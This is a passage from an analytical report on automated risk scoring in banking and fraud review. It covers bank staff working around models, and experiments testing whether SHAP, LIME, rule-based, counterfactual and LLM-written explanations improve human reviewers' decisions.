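Some banks now openly leave the lowest-risk alerts to a model. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) follows a trial at a European bank, with 23 interviews conducted there between August 2020 and August 2021. Between 70 and 100 rules generate the bank's alerts. For some of the simpler rules, a random forest then scores each alert from 1 to 100. In one version of the trial, it closed the alerts with the lowest scores, which cut the investigators' workload by about 20%.

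Investigators never saw the alerts that the model closed and were not accountable for them. The developers were responsible, and one developer doubted that anyone could fully explain why the model had closed some alerts and left others open. Investigators have to write a comment giving the outcome when they close an alert, but the model left only its score. Auditors and supervisors may ask the bank to justify a single closure, and the people who plan the investigators' work would then have to find reasons for the model's decision.

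Under this arrangement, as under U.S. Bank's caps, nobody routinely investigates the low-ranked cases. But the European bank had agreed how much risk it would accept, and a dedicated team checked the alerts that the model closed. If those checks are thorough and the bank acts on the results, automatic closure is a reasoned decision about where to spend people's time. It becomes a workaround if the checks lapse, or if managers trying to meet a staffing target keep raising the score below which alerts close.

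In the other version of the trial, investigators made every decision themselves but could see whether the model rated an alert as low, medium or high priority. One admitted that the rating influenced how they treated an alert. A capacity planner didn't know what the scores meant and couldn't recall any documentation that explained them. Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that low scores could lead investigators to put in less effort. So returning responsibility to the investigators would not guarantee that they judged each alert on its merits, though the interviews can't show how often their effort dropped.

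### Would explaining every flag end these workarounds?

The caps at U.S. Bank had almost nothing to do with opacity. Managers had test results showing what the caps hid, and explaining every alert would not have given them more investigators. The officers whom Berg and colleagues studied didn't need an explanation either, because they could change a figure and see how the rating changed. A list of the inputs that had lowered the rating would have saved them some attempts. The Dutch bank that kept its traffic-light model secret from its middle office worried that staff would use knowledge of the model in this way.

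The CleverLoan consultants resented not being able to explain decisions to customers, and clear reasons would have relieved some of that resentment. But they missed the authority to decide most of all. A consultant who knows the exact rule about length of stay can also falsify the date more reliably than one who has to guess.

Explanations can help most with defensive reporting, because it comes from uncertainty as well as incentives. In the example above, suppose better-explained alerts made the bank's impressions right 99% of the time instead of 90%. If the government still uncovered 1% of unreported laundering, the fine at which the bank starts to report everything would rise from $1.72 million to about $18.8 million. As long as any doubt remained, a large enough fine would still make the bank report everything, and explanations that only sounded convincing would not raise that threshold.

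A usable explanation would also help the European bank answer its auditors, but the bank would still have a reason to close alerts automatically, because doing so saves work. Which causes matter in each case is an inference, since none of these researchers compared explained with unexplained flags while keeping pay, staffing and penalties the same.

### When a workaround repairs a bad decision

People who work around a system often say they are correcting its mistakes, and sometimes they are. Typing errors happen, and CleverLoan's supplier accepts that some changes after a red decision are honest corrections. Rules can also be too crude for the case. In *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), the German research institute HIIG's account of bank lending, an adviser recalls parents on parental leave who he thought could never get a mortgage from the bank. A caseworker found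 their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. Their income had dropped only temporarily, which a fixed rule might not take into account.

If the defence is right and officers are correcting bad decisions, the loans they push through should perform as well as others with the same final rating. At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, loans at the cut-off that had taken more than two attempts performed worse, so correcting bad decisions can't have been the main reason for the changes, though some individual changes may have been justified. Nobody has published the figures needed to test the defence for the CleverLoan consultants.

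Even a justified change does damage if the person making it enters something false. The adviser's mortgage went through as an exception, so the bank could later look at how such exceptions performed and improve the rule. A consultant who records a recent arrival as a two-year resident leaves no record of an exception. CleverLoan adjusts its criteria based on how customers repay, so if this customer repays every instalment, the system will count that in favour of people who have lived in Germany for two years, and the rule that wrongly excluded the customer will still apply to other recent arrivals.

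## Do feature attributions help fraud analysts decide?

Researchers have twice tested feature attributions on the three fraud analysts who work for the online merchant described earlier. Neither experiment found that attributions significantly improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the risk score alone. An explanation can't do much about a loan officer's bonus or a bank's shortage of investigators, but it should have a better chance of helping an analyst who wants to get an order right and has about a minute to do it.

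### What a feature attribution describes

A feature attribution splits a score into parts. Suppose the average order scores 300 and an analyst opens one that scores 560. With invented numbers, the explanation might look like this:

| | Points |
|---|---|
| Average score | 300 |
| Shipping address far from billing address | +170 |
| Card first used this week | +120 |
| Customer account three years old | −30 |
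| **Score of this order** | **560** |

SHAP calculates the parts with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among those who contributed to it. The software measures how much the score changes when it adds one fact about the order. The change can depend on which facts it has already added, so the software averages the change over every possible sequence of facts.

A model with only two inputs shows the calculation. Suppose it gives a score of 300 with neither fact, 400 with the address alone, 350 with the card alone, and 560 with both. The contributions are then

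address: ½ × (400 − 300) + ½ × (560 − 350) = 155

card: ½ × (350 − 300) + ½ × (560 − 400) = 105

and 300 + 155 + 105 = 560. Separately, the two facts would add only 150 points. The other 110 come from the combination, and the method gives half to each. An analyst who sees +155 and +105 can't tell that the combination matters.

A model usually can't score an order with missing fields, so the software has to fill them in, for example with values from other orders. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley calculation that differ in what replaces a missing field. These versions can give a field different contributions for the same order and score.

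Explanations also vary between methods. LIME makes thousands of slightly altered copies of an order, scores them all, and fits a simple additive model to the results. TreeInterpreter works only on models built from decision trees, like the merchant's. Researchers applied SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter to the merchant's orders and kept the six features, out of 111, that contributed most. For a given order, SHAP and TreeInterpreter agreed on 53% of these features. LIME and TreeInterpreter agreed on only 23.5%, or between one and two of the six.

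These numbers all describe the model. "+170" means that the address raised the score by 170 points, not that the address is strong evidence of fraud. If the model has learned a coincidence, an attribution can still accurately report how much it changed the score. An honest customer sending a present and a thief whose order has the same recorded details will get the same score and the same explanation.

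*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) suggests two ways an accurate description of the model could still help an analyst. She may rightly distrust a score if she finds the main reason for it unconvincing, and a feature's large contribution may draw her attention to a detail she had overlooked.

### The first experiment: half the orders were fraudulent

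Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the merchant's analysts 1,300 past orders from the review band. The analysts decided 200 from the order data alone, then 200 with the model's score added, and finally 900 with the score and an explanation, 300 for each explanation method. Each explanation listed six features, with those that raised the score in red and those that lowered it in green. The analysts could approve or decline an order but not escalate it. The researchers chose the sample so that half the orders were fraudulent.

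| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

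The score made the analysts faster but apparently much less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, which is about what they would have achieved by guessing at random, since half the orders were fraudulent. The fall is significant at the 10% level that the researchers used (p = 0.08), but not at the more common 5% level.

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of orders. The published rates imply that about 46% of the orders in the data-only results were fraudulent, compared with 53% in the score results. The analysts approved about three-quarters of the orders they saw, so more fraud meant more mistakes. If half the orders in each set had been fraudulent, their accuracy would have fallen from about 60% to about 53%.

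Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. They had chosen their sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, but no explanation raised accuracy by more than 9 points over the score alone.

### The second experiment: a realistic fraud rate

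Amarasinghe and colleagues brought the same analysts back and changed the conditions that had differed most from the analysts' real job. About 15% of the orders were now fraudulent, as in the real review band, and the analysts could escalate an order to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 unseen orders with each version of the screen. Two new versions showed sham explanations, one made of randomly chosen features and the other of irrelevant details.

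The times below include the ten minutes that the researchers added for each escalation, and they assumed that the senior colleague always decided correctly. "Regret" in the table measures the merchant's losses, so lower is better.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Seconds per order | Frauds caught | Honest orders declined | Precision of declines | Approved | Declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
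| Order data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30.7% | 71.7% | 22.4% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 12.0% | 42.0% | 80.8% | 17.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 83.1% | 13.7% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 12.1% | 37.0% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 8.0% | 43.3% | 85.2% | 12.2% | 2.6% |
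| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 10.0% | 42.0% | 85.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 36.5% | 85.8% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate (p = 0.03). They caught the same share of frauds as before but declined fewer legitimate orders.

The two experiments therefore gave different results for the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the first experiment's sample confused analysts because it contained much more fraud than they were used to seeing. That could explain why they approved too many orders. But a different fraud rate should mostly change how readily analysts decline an order, not how well they distinguish frauds from honest orders. With the score, they declined 25% of frauds and 20% of honest orders in the first experiment, compared with 49% and 12% in the second. The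 first figures come from only about 200 orders, so chance may account for much of the difference.

The score also cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds, mostly because analysts escalated fewer orders. Without the ten minutes added for each escalation, the averages would be about 44 seconds with the data alone and 38 with the score, so the analysts' own work accounts for only 6 of the 28 seconds saved. A merchant would gain less if its senior analysts take less than ten minutes or if it wants doubtful orders escalated.

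### Counting losses instead of mistakes

Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were with any version of the screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore judged decisions mainly by *percent dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

regret = (3 × *value of frauds approved* + 0.8 × *value of honest orders declined*) / (4 × *value of all honest orders*).

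The 3 and the 0.8 are the costs given earlier for the two mistakes. An honest order counts for 4 times its value because it brings in its own price plus an estimated 3 times as much in later business. The researchers based that estimate on customers who returned to the merchant an average of 2.3 times in a year.

Suppose a merchant receives 100 orders of equal value, and 15 are fraudulent. If the analysts approve 8 of the frauds and decline 10 of the 85 honest orders, the merchant loses 8 × 3 + 10 × 0.8 = 32 times the value of an order. It could have earned 85 × 4 = 340 times that value, so regret is 32/340, or 9.4%. Approving everything would result in 15 mistakes instead of the analysts' 18, but the merchant would lose more money: 15 × 3 = 45 times the value of an order, a regret of 13.2%.

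The paper gives the cost of an approved fraud as −3, but it should be entered in the formula as 3. With −3, every missed fraud would count as a gain, and the decisions in the example would have a regret of −4.7%.

The score improved accuracy, but regret fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement was worth little because the score reduced only wrongful declines, and a missed fraud costs as much as nearly four wrongly declined orders of the same value.

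With real explanations, regret was between 9.7% and 11.6%, somewhat worse than with the score alone, but none of the differences was significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the calculation with other costs, such as a missed fraud costing one to six times the value of the order, and still found no significant difference between any two versions of the screen. SHAP slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by 14. LIME added about 6 seconds, which could be chance.

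### More confidence without better decisions

After each order, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating to 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. The figure rose to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though the increase with SHAP was not significant. They also rated the information on the screen more highly when it included an explanation.

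Analysts were most confident with LIME and rated it best for information, but it also had the highest regret. In the first experiment, the same analysts had liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations often repeated the same features, one of which appeared in 90% of them. The questions differed between the experiments, but a merchant that relied on its analysts' opinions might have chosen a different explanation method each time.

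The two kinds of sham explanation help interpret the higher confidence. One listed features drawn at random from the model's inputs. The other listed details such as the seconds in the order's time stamp, the last two digits of the card number, or whether the amount contained a 4, each marked at random as raising or lowering the score. If any list of reasons reassures people, these sham explanations should have raised confidence too.

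When the explanations were shams, showing random features or irrelevant details, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone. They rated the information lower than when they had only the order data, although those data were still on the screen. So they could tell a sensible explanation from a sham one. But regret was about the same as with real explanations, at 9.0% with random features and 9.7% with irrelevant details. The analysts' doubts about the shams didn't lead them to escalate more orders.

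The table shows that analysts took longer with SHAP than with random features because they escalated more often. Without the ten minutes added for each escalation, they took about 48 seconds per order with SHAP and about 49 with random features. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest instead that the analysts, who saw the random features last, had learned by then to ignore unhelpful explanations. The time difference isn't evidence of that, since it came from the escalations.

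The share of frauds caught is less reassuring than the figures for regret. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone, about 39% with real explanations and 30% with irrelevant details. Each figure is based on only about 75 frauds, so the fall of ten points could be chance, but the fall of nearly twenty is harder to attribute to chance. Either the extra material distracted the analysts or they became more lenient as the experiment went on.

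### What three analysts can show

The design can't separate distraction from growing leniency, because the analysts went through the stages in a fixed order. They saw the data alone first, then the score, then SHAP and the other real explanations, and finally the sham explanations. They approved 72% of orders at the beginning and 86% at the end. Practice or boredom could have produced that rise regardless of what was on the screen.

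The fixed order also makes the benefit of the score less certain. In both experiments, the analysts saw the score only after practising without it, and people usually get faster with practice. The slowdown with explanations is more convincing, since practice should have made the analysts faster by then. Some of the slowdown may still come from being in an experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that at least some of the analysts made an effort to check the explanations against the data, which they might not have done at work.

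The merchant had only three analysts, so the researchers could assign orders at random but not people. The results were the same after statistical adjustments for differences between the analysts, but they can't show how other analysts would behave, especially beginners who know less about what fraud looks like.

The second experiment could also have missed a useful effect. If all orders had the same value, regret would have to differ by about 2.5 percentage points between two versions of the screen to be significant at the 10% level. The actual threshold is higher because real orders vary in value. Regret with the score alone was 8.9%, so an explanation could cut the merchant's losses by a quarter without the experiment reliably detecting it. The results give little reason to expect such a cut, because regret was higher with all three real explanations, but they are weaker evidence against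 a small benefit than against a large one.

Finally, the analysts saw only orders that the model found hard to classify. An explanation might be more useful when the model is confident but wrong, because a strange reason would stand out. But this merchant's software automatically decides most orders the model is confident about, so no analyst reads the explanations for them.

### Why didn't the attributions help?

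Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model and the analysts relied on the same signals. If an analyst already knows that a distant shipping address is suspicious, an explanation that highlights the address only gives her more to read. The explanation would help if she had missed the address, or if the model had given it far too much weight and she knew why.

Attributions also give limited information because an order's contributions always add up to the difference between its score and the average. If the average is 300, as in the example, the contributions for every order in the review band total between 200 and 317 points, whether or not the order is fraudulent. The explanation can only show how those points divide among the features. To benefit, an analyst must know which divisions are more typical of fraud, and nobody had told these analysts.

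An unreviewed manuscript, *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, compares how concentrated the explanations are for correct and false alerts. It uses a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, and models that flag at most 1% of honest transactions. On average, the three most important features accounted for about 54% of the total contributions when an alert was correct and 55% when it was false, so an analyst couldn't identify false alarms by how concentrated their explanations were. The comparison doesn't show that true and false alarms have the same reasons, because equally concentrated explanations can name completely different features.

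Feature attributions also don't show whether a score is misleading, because they only divide it into contributions from each feature. Weerts and colleagues' companion paper, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), points out that raw model scores are often poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 need not correspond to an 80% chance of fraud.

In interviews after the second experiment, the three analysts described using the explanations in different ways. One looked at them for hints about where to search, but how carefully depended on whether the explanations consistently matched what the analyst already knew. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result. The third read them carefully, checked them, and expected to work faster only after coming to trust them.

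An analyst who ignores explanations that contradict her view will use explanations mainly to confirm it. She may become more confident without changing her decision, which fits the ratings. She would also discard the explanations most likely to reveal a mistake, either her own or the model's.

The model alone can't provide the track record these analysts asked for, because someone has to record how earlier orders turned out. The analysts also missed the regular feedback they get at work, which might have taught them when to heed a particular reason. One analyst wanted all the important facts in one window, to avoid scrolling.

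Weerts and colleagues found similar habits among students. In one experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model was right to predict that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case first with the model's score and then with a SHAP explanation added. Their accuracy was 59% with the score alone and 61% with the explanation, and a statistical test ruled out a difference as large as 5 points. The students took an explanation that seemed intuitive as evidence that the prediction was correct, and usually adjusted the model's score in their heads when the explanation didn't seem intuitive.

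A plausible explanation is evidence that a prediction is correct only if correct predictions have plausible explanations more often than wrong ones do. If false alarms come with equally plausible explanations, analysts who treat plausibility as confirmation become more confident in false alarms as well as correct flags.

The explanations did affect what people thought about. In a second experiment, 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics. For one pupil, only 2 of 20 participants without an explanation mentioned absences from school, compared with 11 of 29 whose explanation showed that absences contributed heavily to the prediction. Yet explanations again made no significant difference to accuracy. Drawing attention to a fact improves a decision only if people have been giving that fact too little weight.

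### Studies since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the merchant experiments with a larger group of professional analysts. The closest follow-up, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, collected 3,735 reviews from 37 participants. Only five were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. The cases included real card payments and public data on loans, incomes and the health of pregnant women.

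This study randomised which explanation participants saw, included cases with no explanation, and accounted for practice, so a drift like the one in the merchant experiment is less of a problem. None of the eight Shapley versions significantly changed accuracy. Their estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. For someone who is right 80% of the time unaided, that means an accuracy of 75% to 83%, so the estimates are consistent with either modest benefit or modest harm.

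Three of the versions raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues treat confidence without accuracy as a sign of automation bias. Their warning is reasonable, but showing the bias would require evidence that people accepted more of the model's mistakes when they had an explanation. An analyst who is more confident but makes the same decisions costs the merchant nothing extra, unless her confidence keeps her from escalating orders or learning from errors. In the second merchant experiment, real explanations raised confidence but did not significantly change how often analysts escalated.

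The participants did much worse on cases where the model's score was further from the truth. A reviewer adds most by disagreeing in those cases, so a useful explanation would matter most there. The published analysis doesn't test whether explanations helped more in those cases than in others. It also estimates one overall effect across all the datasets, so it could miss a benefit confined to professional analysts reviewing card payments.

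Researchers from Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, took part in the follow-up and both merchant experiments, so these studies are not fully independent of one another. However, the company has no obvious motive for reporting that explanations don't help.

Attributions may be more useful for writing up a decision than for making it. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit and compliance professionals rated SHAP explanations of 20 flagged transactions. They said the explanations, unlike a bare score, gave them the language they needed to draft audit findings. The study did not test whether those findings would have been correct. An auditor who writes that an unusually large amount raised the score has explained why the software flagged the payment, but still has to find out whether the customer had an innocent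 reason for making it.

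## Which explanations change decisions for the better?

The most favourable evidence comes from a two-stage field experiment at a large microloan company in Asia (Lu and Zhang, 2025, *1 + 1 > 2?*). Human evaluators there improved on the model's decisions when they had both an explanation and a lot of information. Lu and Zhang varied how much information the evaluators had to deal with, whether they took part in the decision or left it to the model, and whether the model's output came with an explanation.

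Evaluators who had only the extensive information or only the explanation did not improve on the model's decisions. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than when the model decided alone. Predictions also became more accurate and gender gaps narrowed, so the company could make fairer decisions without accepting more defaults.

To pass Lu and Zhang's test, evaluators had to correct more of the model's mistakes than they added of their own. Most explanations are tested less strictly. The experiments on the merchant's fraud analysts, for example, compared explanations with a score alone, so an explanation could have counted as a success even if the analysts still did worse than the model.

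Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to rethinking. They started from dual-process theories in psychology, which hold that people judge quickly and by habit unless something prompts them to reason deliberately. Evaluators who had both the information and the explanation noticed new features of a case and connected them with others they had overlooked, some of which could correct the model's mistake. In an invented example, the explanation gives a recent jump in spending as a reason to refuse an applicant. An evaluator with a thin file can only believe or doubt this, but one with a full file can look further and find that the applicant has just moved house to start a better-paid job. Without the explanation, she might not have connected the move with the spending.

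The experiment is stronger evidence that the combination worked than that it worked by making evaluators rethink. Lu and Zhang inferred the rethinking from the evaluators' decisions, and the evaluators may have been more careful just because they had more to read. The fall in defaults was statistically significant but may not have been large, and other lenders' models may leave evaluators fewer mistakes to correct.

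In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview about another of his papers, Lu describes similar results from a field experiment with loan evaluators. Only some evaluators saw the main signals behind the algorithm's recommendations. Those who did didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were more often right when they disagreed. They did best when they overrode recommendations whose stated reasons seemed to contradict each other, and worse when they disagreed too much. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in risky approvals.

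Choosing the right recommendations to override can matter more than overriding more of them. In the earlier example, a reviewer overrode 14 of a model's 100 recommendations. Only 6 of those overrides were right, so the number of errors rose from 10 to 12. If an explanation had helped her get 9 of the 14 right, errors would have fallen to 6.

Lu gives no figures in the interview and doesn't explain how he identified wrongful refusals, which lenders normally can't observe. The two papers share an author and may share data, so the second adds detail to the first but doesn't independently confirm it.

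### When is an explanation worth checking?

If reviewers defer to a model to save effort, an explanation should reduce how often they accept its mistakes only if it lets them spot those mistakes with less effort than judging the whole case from scratch. An explanation that merely describes the model's reasoning gives them more to read without making mistakes easier to find.

The argument about effort from the recruiter experiment can be extended to show this. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Judging a case afresh costs the reviewer *C*, measured as a share of what a correct decision is worth, and always gives the right answer. Checking the explanation costs *c* and exposes a share *q* of the wrong recommendations. Her three options are then worth

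accepting the recommendation: 1 − *e*

judging the case afresh: 1 − *C*

checking the explanation: 1 − *e*(1 − *q*) − *c*.

Checking the explanation is better than accepting only if *qe* is greater than *c*. It is better than judging afresh only if *c* + *e*(1 − *q*) is less than *C*. With a model that is wrong in 15% of cases, a reviewer who always takes the best option would behave as follows:

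| Cost of judging afresh | Cost of checking the explanation | Wrong recommendations it exposes | What the reviewer does | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | No explanation | – | Accepts everything | 15 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 60% | Checks the explanation | 6 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 10% | Accepts everything | 15 |
| 0.10 | No explanation | – | Judges every case afresh | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 60% | Checks the explanation | 6 |

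The same explanation can help a hurried reviewer and make a careful one less accurate. In the top three rows, judging each case from scratch is too much work, so the reviewer relies on the model. An explanation she can check cuts her errors from 15 to 6, while one that exposes few mistakes changes nothing. In the bottom two rows, she would have examined every case properly without an explanation. A convenient explanation leads her to do a quicker, less thorough check, and her errors rise from 0 to 6.

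Suppose an AI system recommends refusing a loan and gives a recorded monthly income of €1,900 as the main reason. The loan officer can open the payslip, see that the income is really €2,900, and correct the recommendation in under a minute. If the reason given is instead that the applicant's pattern of account use resembles that of past defaulters, no document in the file can confirm or refute it, so the officer has to trust it, ignore it or assess the whole application.

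Even the income explanation exposes only some errors. If the payslip shows €1,900, the officer knows that the model had the right figure but not whether it gave that figure too much weight. The contradictory reasons that Lu describes may be valuable because they reveal a different kind of mistake and the evaluator can see them without opening another document.

The calculation assumes that checking an explanation never leads a reviewer to reject good advice. In practice, reviewers sometimes reject it because a sound reason looks odd to them.

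### Would reviewers look at the explanations that help?

An explanation that is easy to check still helps only people who look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers, using an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations.

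Some of the explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. Some participants avoided the explanations, but did so less when the explanations were presented as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. They apparently preferred not to learn something that would have made them uncomfortable with the profitable decision.

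Whether these overrides were improvements depends on what the lender wants from its reviewers. They probably reduced profit, and a study that counted only correct predictions of repayment would record some of them as mistakes. But American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a compliance department might consider them the most valuable overrides. Lenders who pay officers only for repayment may discourage them from looking for discrimination.

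A second experiment tested how much people value explanations. According to its registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, participants predicted whether past borrowers had defaulted and stated what they would pay to see an explanation. They undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. They failed to think through how an explanation would change the meaning of what they already knew. An explanation could similarly help the loan officer who learns of a lawsuit, because she needs to know whether the AI has already counted it.

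A bank that lets reviewers choose whether to open explanations may therefore find that few do, and wrongly conclude that the explanations are useless. Unhelpful explanations can also be popular, as the fraud analysts' confidence in LIME showed.

### Attributions, rules, counterfactuals and past cases

Highlighting the model's main reasons can do harm. *Explainable AI and Information Processing* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz) reports an online experiment in which participants decided whether to invest in borrowers, each described by ten characteristics. They assessed ten borrowers, then 20 others with an AI's help, and then the first ten again. In the middle stage, one group saw only the AI's output and another also saw a graphical explanation.

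In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a pooled analysis of research on explainable AI (XAI), Haag (2026) reports that the explanations strongly changed how the investors weighed the borrowers' characteristics and lowered their performance. Lu and Zhang's evaluators also shifted their attention, but they had extensive information to explore. The investors had ten facts, so more attention to some probably meant less to the rest.

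An explanation can also describe the model's reasoning as a rule. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), tested rules called "anchors", which list a few facts that are enough to determine the model's prediction whatever the other facts are. A hypothetical anchor is that the model will predict reoffending for any defendant under 25 with more than three earlier offences.

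Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 crowd workers and divided them into six groups of 50. Half the workers judged whether people had high incomes, and the other half judged whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. For each task, one group had no AI, one saw the AI's predictions, and one saw the predictions with anchors. Everyone did 10 practice cases and then 50 more, and learned after each case whether they were right. The AI was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

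Predictions made participants more accurate on income, but adding anchors made no significant further difference (p = 0.28). Neither the predictions nor the anchors helped on reoffending. Participants had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and the anchors didn't significantly improve it. This fits the verification account. Even if an anchor describes the model perfectly, a participant who reads that the model relies on age and past offences can't easily find out whether those facts are misleading in this case.

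A counterfactual explanation could make such a check easier. If the loan officer learns that the application would have passed with a recorded income €200 higher, she knows which figure mattered and how large an error would change the result. If the income on the payslip is only €50 higher than recorded, she can stop checking income. But she also knows exactly what to type to get a pass, so a bank that pays its officers by loan volume may see more manipulation as well as more corrections.

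Unlike a list of features, similar past cases include a record of what happened. If nine of the ten most similar alerts turned out to be false, a reviewer has a rough idea of how much evidence to demand. Weerts and colleagues have proposed helping fraud analysts this way. However, the record is only as reliable as the outcomes in it, and in lending and money-laundering work many outcomes are unknown. If an investigator sees ten similar alerts that colleagues closed, all ten closures might reflect the same mistake.

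### Explanations written by language models

Large language models can combine several of these formats in a written argument. Their explanations are easier to read than a chart of contributions, but a fluent paragraph can contain facts that appear nowhere in the file.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose a design for anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts that tries to prevent this. Suppose a café owner makes nine cash deposits, each just below the amount the bank must report. The software retrieves the bank's policy on split deposits, the customer's profile, the transactions and similar earlier cases, and numbers each item. The language model then recommends dismissing the alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case. It must cite an item for each factual claim and list supporting evidence separately from contradictory or missing evidence, such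 as the café's till records.

Another program checks that the cited items exist and that the draft states their amounts and dates correctly. If it finds an error, it returns the draft with the error marked. Finally, the software changes the case, for example by removing the deposits cited to justify escalation, and runs the model again. If the recommendation and its reasons stay the same, the stated reason probably didn't determine the recommendation.

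Torres and colleagues tested the design mainly on artificial transactions and alerts. The full version caught 75% of the cases that should have been escalated, and 53% of its escalations were right. A language model without retrieved evidence caught 60%, and 31% of its escalations were right. The share of citations that pointed to real items rose from 62% to 98%.

The explanations still contained errors. Only 88% of sentences had a cited item that contained the names and figures mentioned. If these failures are independent, a five-sentence explanation has a 47% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. The test also didn't check whether the evidence justified the conclusion, so a sentence that correctly reported nine deposits could pass even if it wrongly inferred a crime from them.

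No investigator used the system in these tests. Torres and colleagues leave expert review of the explanations to future work, so nobody knows whether the design would improve human decisions. The citations should make it easier to confirm that a deposit happened. But an investigator's hardest question is often whether the deposits have an innocent reason. Knowing what evidence is missing may help her more with that question, because she can then ask for it.

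Most studies of how people use written explanations have dealt with tasks other than reviewing risk flags. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited online participants to answer questions on reading, facts, specialist knowledge and deception. For the questions on which a language model was least confident, some participants saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each.

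This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Participants gained 17.4 percentage points where the model's answer was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Most of the total improvement came from adopting correct suggestions, but the smaller gain still accounts for about a third of it because the model was wrong on most of these questions. Nobody saw the two answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

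Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people to answer only those on which the model was unsure. In principle, this reduces the work of checking. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions, 25 on reading and 18 on very hard exam questions, though each figure comes from at most about 30 questions. Accuracy did not rise on deception questions. They suggest that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone was being deceptive. Fraud review could have the same problem, because every fact in a case can be correct while the pattern is suspicious.

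There is less evidence from finance. In *Enhancing Decision-Making in Anti-Money Laundering with Explainable AI (XAI) Visualization*, Nguyen (2025) studied ten participants who wrote rules for labelling money-laundering data, some with help from a language model. Those with help finished sooner and found the tool easier to use, but some wanted clearer reasons for the model's suggestions. The task did not involve deciding on alerts.

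A registered trial, *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, should provide better evidence on whether an AI assistant helps working loan officers. It gives the assistant to officers whose staff numbers end in an odd digit and measures how many loans they approve and how those loans perform. The trial was scheduled to end on 30 September 2026. It tests the assistant as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of any explanations the assistant gives.

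The table brings together what each format did to decisions, whatever people thought of it.

| Format | Participants | Task | Effect on decisions | Was the model sometimes wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with extensive information (Lu and Zhang) | Evaluators at a microloan company | Real loan decisions | Fewer defaults than with the model alone | Yes |
| The algorithm's main signals (Arizona State University) | Loan evaluators | Real loan decisions | Better-chosen overrides and fewer wrongful refusals | Yes |
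| SHAP feature attribution (Weerts and colleagues) | 102 undergraduates | Judging predictions of income | No significant change in accuracy | Yes |
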